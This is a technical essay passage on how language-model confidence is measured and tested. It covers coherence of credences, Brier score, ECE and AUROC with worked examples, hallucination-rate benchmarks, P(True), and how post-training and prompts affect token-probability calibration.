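Suppose a model's credence is 0.70 that the bridge opened in 1932 and 0.60 that it did not, for a total of 1.30. A standard argument against such credences uses the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better.

| Credences in "1932" and "not 1932" | Score if the year was 1932 | Score if it was not |
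|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The credences that add up to 1 score better whatever the year was. The philosopher James Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the truth is. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that rationality requires coherence of any model that aims at truth. On their view, a model with credences of 0.70 and 0.60 would be irrational but would still have credences. Herrmann and Levinstein think incoherence is also a reason not to call the state a belief, though they do not require perfect coherence, since people are incoherent too.

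Incoherent numbers could also come from a poor way of measuring confidence. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items, telling the model each time that exactly one of three labels applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, so the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the totals from token probabilities were off by 0.293 on average. They were usually too low, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model favoured "no" both times. When the same model stated its probabilities in text, the totals were off by only 0.122 and were slightly too high on average. With Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, they were off by 0.064, although its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

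Qwen's errors changed size and direction with the measurement method, so much of the incoherence in its token probabilities must come from the method. This does not prove that Qwen has coherent credences. A program that answered 0.5 to everything would pass the negation test perfectly without having any opinion, and would fail only when someone added up its probabilities for the three labels.

Coherence over time is a further test. A Bayesian changes a credence when new evidence bears on the claim and leaves it alone otherwise. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models had high confidence when the prompt included evidence that fitted the question, and low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. Irrelevant text should not reduce confidence, so the low confidence is reasonable only if the model was already unsure. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that this requirement applies to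 current models, since it is unclear what counts as evidence for them.

### Whether one number predicts many decisions

If a model has a degree of confidence, what it says and what it decides should both reflect the same number. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder used three prompts to ask how likely the outcome was and 13 to ask for a decision.

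Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above one third. The same threshold applies when missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of the number inferred from all the other responses. The software drew every reply at random at a temperature of 1, so single reports were informative despite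 the randomness that worries Keeling and Street.

Weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for acting when the problem was a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may have one underlying degree of belief but convert it into answers differently for each kind of question. Its answers could then be incoherent even though they all depended on the same degree of belief.

These results are the best support so far for treating confidence as a disposition to act, but they have two limits. The method uses the stated probability to set the scale of the inferred number, so it cannot check whether a stated 0.70 is too high. The prompts also supplied evidence about a patient, a game or an experiment, and a model that estimates a patient's risk consistently might not be consistent in its confidence about a date it recalls from training.

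A degree of confidence may also belong to a conversation more than to a model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

A mentalist would also want evidence from inside the model. The strongest evidence would be an internal quantity that researchers could read the same way for claims and their negations across many subjects. Altering it would change both the stated number and the model's decisions. If researchers could change the stated number while the model went on answering, declining and betting as before, that would suggest that the number was only a report.

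## How a confidence score is tested

Researchers can check whether a confidence score predicts which answers are right, however the score is produced. They need a score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The check measures both calibration, which is how closely the scores match accuracy, and discrimination, which is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

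### A worked example

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a score of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a score of 0.6, and two of those are right.

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence score. If the model were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Both points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean it was underconfident.

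The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. A researcher sorts the answers into bins, which are groups with similar scores, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − mean scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number. The example gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.15.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

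AUROC = P(score of right answer > score of wrong answer) + ½ P(tie)

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the scores tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Only the order of the scores matters, so subtracting 0.3 from all ten answers' scores would leave the AUROC unchanged.

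For a whole test, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.225.

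Suppose the model gives all ten answers a score of 0.6, like the constant 0.54 in the bridge example. Six of the ten are right, so the ECE falls to 0, but every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. A better correction would keep the two groups separate by changing 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
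| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Anyone with enough questions and known answers can make this correction. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because replacing 0.9 with another number won't separate the one wrong answer with that score from the four right ones.

### Why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if people can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually hold. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and someone reports p. The squared penalty is (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is:

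q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. With q at 0.70, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.70 and about 0.27 for reporting 0.95. Subtracting these penalties from a dollar gives the economists' payments of 79 and 73 cents.

Many plausible rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference between p and the outcome, someone who thinks the probability is 0.70 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.70 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule would encourage false certainty. ECE is not proper either. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push it towards zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy on the test.

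The same algebra splits a Brier score into two parts. In the example, the squared gaps between score and accuracy average 0.025. The remaining 0.20 is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) in the two groups, which shrinks as each group comes closer to being all right or all wrong. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and discrimination, but a poor score alone doesn't show which one is poor. It also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than any in the table, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

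### The discrimination gap

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and found that well-calibrated models were not necessarily good at discrimination, which means ranking right answers above wrong ones. High accuracy did not guarantee reliable confidence scores either. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while a less accurate Qwen3 model had more reliable scores.

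Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that poor discrimination is the main reason models still state falsehoods as facts. They say models have improved on factual questions mostly because developers have trained more facts into them, and much less because the models have become better at separating what they know from what they don't. Most of the AUROC values they collected from earlier research lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One method based on repeated answers averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

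Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to see what such values mean in practice. They drew the scores of right answers from a distribution weighted toward high values and those of wrong answers from one weighted toward low values. The two distributions overlapped heavily. The researchers then adjusted the scores until these were almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71, as in the example with ten answers. They next had the simulated model decline to answer whenever its score fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold until errors fell from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

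The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the model declines. The simulated model answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong. To reduce that to one in twenty, the model would have to decline considerably more questions.

The simulation shows how many right answers are lost when scores overlap, but the exact loss depends on where they overlap as well as on the AUROC. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers kept against errors remaining. The models in their examples are several generations old. They also conjecture that models may never be able to separate truths from errors perfectly. They acknowledge the opposing view that better probes could find the missing information in a model's activations, but doubt it because existing probes generalise poorly.

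### Answering, declining and expressing doubt

The simulated model can only answer or decline. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can also answer and express doubt. If a model has a calibrated confidence of 0.60 in each of 100 answers, about 60 of them are right. Declining to give any of them loses those 60 right answers, while stating them all flatly misleads the user about 40 times. If the model instead adds "I'm about 60% sure" to each answer, the user still gets the right answers and is warned to check. Yona and colleagues would use the word "hallucination" only for errors without a suitable warning.

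The new definition does not remove any errors, and the user still can't tell which 40 answers are wrong. Doubt is most useful to someone who can easily check an answer. It is less useful in a program that must either delete a file or keep it, because the program still has to turn 0.60 into a decision. But a stated score lets each user set a threshold, whereas a model that declines to answer in effect applies one threshold, chosen by its developer, to everyone. Someone settling a bet with a friend might accept 0.60 for the bridge's opening date, while a historian writing a book would look it up.

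Figures on declining are easier to find than figures on calibration. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. The models answer short questions from fields such as law, health and software without web search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test's "hallucination rate" is:

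incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of no answer. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions for the current version of the test. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra.

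Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% rate applies only to the remaining 42%, so it answered about 5% of all the questions wrongly. The shares for Opus 5.5 can be calculated from its overall mark of 48, if that mark is still the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as it was in the original version. That formula fits both Gemini models to within rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
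|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |

The Gemini models may be better at recognising what they don't know, but a low hallucination rate can also come from caution. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. If the model in the worked example answers all ten questions, it gets four wrong and declines none, so its rate is 100%. If it answers only when its confidence is 0.9, it gets one wrong and declines five, and the rate falls to 17%. Its accuracy also falls, from 60% to 40%, but its confidence in each answer and its discrimination are unchanged.

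A fall in the rate is more informative when accuracy does not also fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the earlier set of questions, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. Greater caution alone would normally have reduced the number of right answers. But the newer model may also have stored more facts, which could have hidden that reduction.

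A score for every answer avoids this ambiguity. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced one in November for decision models, which choose from fixed options and return a probability for each. Suppose a company accepts an answer when its probability p is above a threshold t, and otherwise passes the question to a person. Passing earns nothing, a right answer earns 1 − t, and a wrong one loses t, so answering breaks even when the chance of being right is exactly t. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. Putting this on a scale from 0 to 100 gives the published formula, in which c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

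Decision Score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

The average of this score over a test is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score), so good calibration can make up for lower accuracy. On a document-reading test, a model called Clef was right 36% of the time with a Brier score of 0.27, and Celeris-1.1 Decision was right 24% of the time with a Brier score of 0.15, so both averaged 54.5.

Two small general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored 77 and 76 on the index that combines this measure with others, ahead of the best decision model at 73. These scores mix accuracy, calibration and consistency, so they don't show how well calibrated either model is. Developers could publish calibration results separately but often don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test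 results but no calibration figures.

### How measurements can mislead

Every measure depends on somebody deciding which answers are correct. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that is always right and always reports a confidence of 1 will appear to have an ECE of 0.05. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous and erroneous questions when it updated AA-Omniscience in October. The grading rules also matter. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues published require a number to be right to the last significant figure, but count "1.75" as correct when the reference answer is 1.73 metres. Under the same instructions, "I am not aware" followed by two possible names counts as not attempted, although that reply expresses doubt and includes the right name.

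A researcher also has to decide what counts as one answer. In the document test, a document passed only if the model got all 15 answers right. The decision model Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of individual answers right but passed only 63% of the documents, as expected if the 15 answers were independent (0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.63). A score calibrated for single answers would be far too high as an estimate of the chance that the whole document was right.

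The choice of bins can change the ECE considerably. Suppose four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right instead of two. The model would then be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and the ECE would still be 0.15. Putting all ten answers in one bin would partly cancel these errors and lower the ECE to 0.05. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE instead. If the ten answers in the constant-score example had slightly different scores around 0.6, and each had its own bin, each bin's accuracy would be either 0 or 1, and the ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.48. Small samples add further error. A perfectly calibrated model gets at least one of five answers at 0.9 wrong 41% of the time, so the gap of 0.1 in the example could easily be chance. Tao and colleagues used ten bins and, as a check, a version of ECE that adapts the bins to where the scores lie.

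Many methods produce only a few different scores. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight values, and more than half of its scores were 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. With a finer score calculated from the model's probabilities for the digits, rejecting 28.1% was enough.

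Bunched scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measure the area under the curve. With only a few thresholds, they have to fill in the gaps between points on the curve with either straight lines or steps. Straight lines include points between the thresholds that users can't choose. For Qwen3-32B, measuring confidence by agreement among four repeated answers ranked either first or last of five methods, depending on how the gaps were filled.

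A score can separate right answers from wrong ones for reasons that have little to do with confidence. Tao and colleagues had another model judge how much uncertainty each reply expressed. Small models often ignored the required format, and the judge tended to rate those replies as highly uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the small models' AUROC rose even though the judge had detected a failure to follow instructions.

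Finally, calibration depends on the questions. A model that always reports 0.9 is calibrated on a test where it gets 90% right and badly overconfident on one where it gets 40% right. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Test designers can produce apparent overconfidence by choosing questions that models tend to get wrong. Jackson and colleagues filtered theirs for difficulty, and they warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold for questions of another difficulty. Tao and colleagues also found better scores on subjects that need reasoning, such as mathematics, than on those that depend on knowledge, such as law.

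The mix of questions also affects AUROC. On a test that combined capital cities with obscure court cases, a score could rank answers well just by being high for capitals and low for court cases. It could do this even if it were answer-independent, and therefore the same for "Paris" and "Lyon" as the capital of France.

### What a test against the truth cannot show

A score should also stay the same when someone rewords a claim, and none of the measures above tests that. Artificial Analysis does so with AA-Symmetry, which rewrites 120 questions by reordering the options, changing the labels or negating the question. A model gets 0 on a question if its preferred answer changes, and otherwise loses marks according to how far that answer's probability moves. Clef kept the same answer across all versions of 67% of the questions, and Mammoth 27B did so for 99%. But Mammoth's high mark came largely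 from confidently choosing "I don't know" every time, so a very consistent score can still give little information about the possible answers.

A model's track record alone can produce good confidence scores. Suppose a librarian knows from a model's past answers that it is right about 90% of the time on bridges and 40% of the time on court cases. The librarian could attach those numbers to new answers. The scores would be calibrated and would discriminate between the two subjects, but they wouldn't describe the model's state when it answered. A model could learn from its training to produce the same numbers by associating topics with error rates.

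A model's reported confidence can match how consistently it answers and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model is asked the same question 100 times, answers "1932" 95 times, and reports 95% confidence, but is wrong because most of its training texts repeated a mistake. If this happens often, its reports will be badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. Checking answers against an answer key cannot distinguish this model from one that reports 95% regardless of how consistently it answers. To distinguish them, a researcher has to compare the reported confidence with a measure of the model's own uncertainty, which is a test of faithfulness.

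## Confidence read from token probabilities

The probabilities a model computes as it writes an answer are the obvious candidate for measuring its uncertainty, since they exist even if nobody asks the model how sure it is. Researchers turn them into a score in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same answer.

### Scoring an answer

To score an answer, which the model need not have written, a researcher gives the model the question followed by the answer and records the probability of each answer token. The product of these probabilities is the sequence probability, which is 0.20 for "It opened in 1932" in the bridge example.

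Each extra token multiplies the total by at most 1, so long answers score low even when every word is easy to predict. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of only 0.12. Many researchers therefore normalise for length by taking the geometric mean of the n token probabilities:

score(y) = p(y | x)^(1/n) = exp[(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)]

The twenty-token answer now scores 0.9. Tao and colleagues used this formula to calculate token scores for their 80 models. But the score is no longer the probability of anything, as the bridge example shows.

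| Answer | Tokens | Sequence probability | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "It opened in 1932" | 4 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| "1931" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "1928" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The normalised scores add up to 1.47. Although both answers make the same claim, the full sentence now ranks above the bare year because the three tokens after "It" each have a probability of 1, which raises the mean.

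A researcher can also use the probability of the first token alone. This suits multiple-choice tests, where the prompt lists lettered options and the researcher reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" after "Answer:". Each option is a single token, so length doesn't matter and the model has no choice of wording. The method is riskier with free-form answers because, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note, assistants often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", and the probability of such a word has little to do with whether the answer is right.

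### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

A string can be improbable for two reasons. The model may give other answers, or it may have other ways of putting the same answer. The probability is the product of the two:

p(string) = p(meaning) × p(string | meaning)

For "1932", this is 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50, where 0.71 is the chance that the model writes the bare year when its answer is 1932. The 0.50 alone does not determine the two factors. A model would also score 0.50 if it always answered 1932 but wrote the bare year only half the time, or if it always wrote a bare year but answered 1932 only half the time. The model is uncertain about the bridge only in the second case. Length normalisation does not help, since it adjusts the score for the number of tokens, not for their meaning.

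Kadavath and colleagues made the same point with the answers "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Both are correct, so a model may split probability between them. They therefore thought it crucial to show the model the possible answers before it chose one. With lettered options, their largest model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

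Listing the options removes the doubt about wording but makes the task easier. The model only has to compare the options, and it may give a high probability to the best of four bad ones. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A calibrated probability for "B" can therefore show that a model compares given answers well, but not how well it would judge "B" on its own.

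### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) to judge a single answer. After the model had answered a question, they wrote a second prompt containing the question and the line "Proposed Answer: George Washington was the first president." They then asked the model whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model continues with "(A)".

The objection about wording only partly applies to P(True), because the answer is in the input. The model chooses between two replies instead of dividing its probability among different ways of writing the answer. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" could both have a P(True) of 0.70, but they couldn't both have a sequence probability of 0.70, because their sequence probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The model also processes the whole answer before giving a verdict, so it may detect a mistake that it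 couldn't foresee at the first token.

P(True) only partly avoids the effect of wording. The wording of the answer still affects the model's activations, so a paraphrase could get a different score, as could a different phrasing of the true-or-false question. The scores also aren't guaranteed to be coherent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate the four options of multiple-choice questions one at a time. Exactly one option was right, so the four scores should have added up to 1, but with P(True) and with two kinds of stated confidence the average total was at least 1.35.

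P(True) comes from asking the model a new question. When asked for a date, a model could write "1932" in 70% of its samples, yet give "1932" a P(True) of 0.40 when asked whether that date is correct. The two numbers would have to match only if both depended on the same underlying degree of confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. Without examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated but did less to improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. For models of every size, the answers of smaller models were easier to judge. One possible reason is that a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

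The score improved further on short-answer tasks when the prompt included five of the model's own samples. In one example, the question is about the third US president, and the samples are Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then has to judge whether Monroe is right. A model could use this list to lower P(True) for an answer it rarely gives, in which case P(True) would partly measure agreement between repeated answers.

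### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that give the same answer would keep uncertainty about wording out of the confidence estimate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated these totals by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, although nobody had trained them to be.

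Their explanation starts from the loss, the penalty that training reduces. For a base model it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on all the questions where a model's favourite answer has a total probability of 0.70, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on this total is:

−0.6 × ln 0.70 − 0.4 × ln 0.30 = 0.696

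If the model scaled down the probabilities of all wordings of its most likely answer until they totalled 0.60, this part of the loss would fall to 0.673. Training should make such easy improvements, so a well-trained base model should have few of them left. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds these adjustments, and have only partial proofs that it does.

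The adjustment also has to be easy to learn. To scale down every wording of "1932", the model must lower the probabilities of both "1932" and "It" at the first token. It therefore has to predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer, though not which answer is right. This is plausible for the date of a bridge, but hardly for a problem that takes ten steps of arithmetic.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Answering in one word or a full sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts if the model anticipates the meaning and not the phrasing. In another test, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a base model's distribution of answers from the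 question alone. The models whose answers the add-ons could predict well were also better calibrated.

A base model's token probabilities can contain calibrated information about facts, but that information is spread over many strings. It also depends on the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### What post-training does to calibration

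The argument works only for a loss that rewards probabilities that match observed frequencies. Instruction tuning on example responses uses the same loss as the original training, but training on human preferences usually does not. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of the open model Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

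Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a wider comparison in their study of post-training and the chat template. They read the probabilities that six models gave to the four answer letters on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE for each version of each model.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
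| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Post-training raised the ECE by 13 percentage points on average, and the template added almost 3 more, for a total of about 16. Accuracy rose by about 5 points over the same steps, but the models' confidence became a worse indicator of when they were wrong. The smaller Gemma model, with its template, got 58% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.42, the same as a model with that accuracy would have if it gave every answer a confidence of 1.

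These questions had lettered options, so uncertainty about how to word the answer can't explain the result. P(True) was also worse calibrated after post-training, in all six pairs, and its average ECE rose from 0.10 for the base models to 0.29 for the post-trained models with their templates.

Some of this damage may be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's early assistants, trained with human feedback, seemed very badly calibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two options become 0.76 and 0.24. The same setting worked each time, which suggests that post-training had mainly exaggerated the model's preferences. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

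Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. In their tests, the post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the base models, including when the score came from token probabilities. They used harder questions than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, and they also scored different text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored one letter after "Answer:". Tao and colleagues averaged over a whole response, after a prompt that asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a statement of uncertainty in a set format. A base model may score badly on this measure only because it is unsure how to format the response. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other, but an answer's token probability can be measured in more than one way, and neither study shows what post-training does to it in general.

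### The same answer after different prompts

The text before an answer can change its token score as much as the choice between two methods of measuring confidence does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed this with five open post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested on four sets of questions. They first asked each model for its best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that the guess was correct. Keeping the guess, the stated probability and the grade of right or wrong fixed, they then placed the guess after three different texts and computed its length-normalised score each time.

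In the first context, the user's turn contained only the question and the word "Answer:", and the assistant's turn began with the guess. In the second, "Answer:" came at the start of the assistant's turn, before the guess. In the third, the user's turn contained the original prompt, and the assistant's turn began with "Guess:", as it had when the model produced the guess.

| Text before the guess | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
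|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Answer:" in the assistant's turn | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Original prompt, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. They ranked answers better than the token scores read after the bare question, but worse than those read after the original prompt. The original prompt raised the token AUROC in all 20 combinations, so it must have changed how the token scores ranked the answers.

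The average ECE of the token scores hardly changed because large increases and decreases offset each other. The mean score was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The higher scores therefore reduced the ECE mainly where a model got most questions right, and increased it where the model got most of them wrong. Before the change of prompt, the ECE of the stated and token scores differed by 0.304 on average. The change moved this difference up or down by 0.287 on average, and reversed which method had the lower ECE in 8 combinations.

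To find the cause, Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time. An instruction to give only a guess and keep it short had the largest effect. With "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, this instruction raised the token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 and the mean score from 0.185 to 0.562. Asking for a probability did not improve the ranking.

Doubt about wording is a likely explanation. An assistant would often reply to a bare question with a sentence, so a short guess gets a low score even if the sentence would give the same answer. The instruction removes most of this doubt. In the bridge example, it might move the 0.20 from "It opened in 1932" to "1932", raising the score of "1932" from 0.50 to 0.70 without adding any information about the bridge. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Both prompts there told the model to give just a letter, and the AUROC difference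 moved by only 0.043 on average, with neither method overtaking the other. The ECE difference also moved little for four of the models, but it still moved a lot for Qwen3.5-9B.

Part of the rise in the mean score comes simply from how the model chose its guesses. It picked the most probable continuation of the original prompt, so each guess was bound to score well after that prompt. Kim and Kang compared these guesses with the same model's answers to another prompt. The two sets scored almost the same after the bare question, but the guesses scored 0.187 higher than the other answers after the original prompt.

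The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. In base models, it was about half as large when measured by ECE, and the token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, many base-model answers had to be discarded because they did not follow the format. Kim and Kang used short English answers and did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

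Token probabilities, like stated confidence, depend on the prompt. They are always probabilities given some text that somebody has to choose, so they aren't a direct reading of the model. Evidence about the bridge in that text can reasonably change the score. An instruction to be brief contains no such evidence, yet it changes both the level of the scores and their order, so the scores fail the requirement that confidence should not depend on wording.

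Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and recommend measuring the score in the context where it will be used. For a model deciding whether to give its own answer, that context is the prompt that produced the answer. The token scores also ranked answers best there. A threshold chosen in one context can be useless in another. For example, a rule that accepts answers scoring above 0.5 would accept an answer with the average score after the original prompt but reject one with the average score after the bare question. Fitting a recalibration in one context and applying it in the other made the Brier score worse in all 20 combinations.

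### Missing probabilities and answers after reasoning

In 2023, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*) already could not get token probabilities from GPT-4 or Claude-v1.3. For models where they could, the probabilities were much better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the open model Llama 2, the average AUROC over 12 multiple-choice tests was 0.74 for token probabilities and 0.55 for stated confidence.

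The researchers then scored each GPT-4 answer using the probability Llama 2 gave its own answer to the same question, even if the two answers differed. They measured accuracy when a user keeps only the highest-scoring answers, averaged over every possible share kept. The average was 80.5% with GPT-4's stated confidence and 82.1% with Llama 2's probabilities. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and half of GPT-4's stated scores were exactly 0.9, which left many ties. So a score can predict GPT-4's mistakes without measuring anything inside GPT-4. Similarly, a model's own token probabilities could predict its mistakes just by reflecting how hard the question is.

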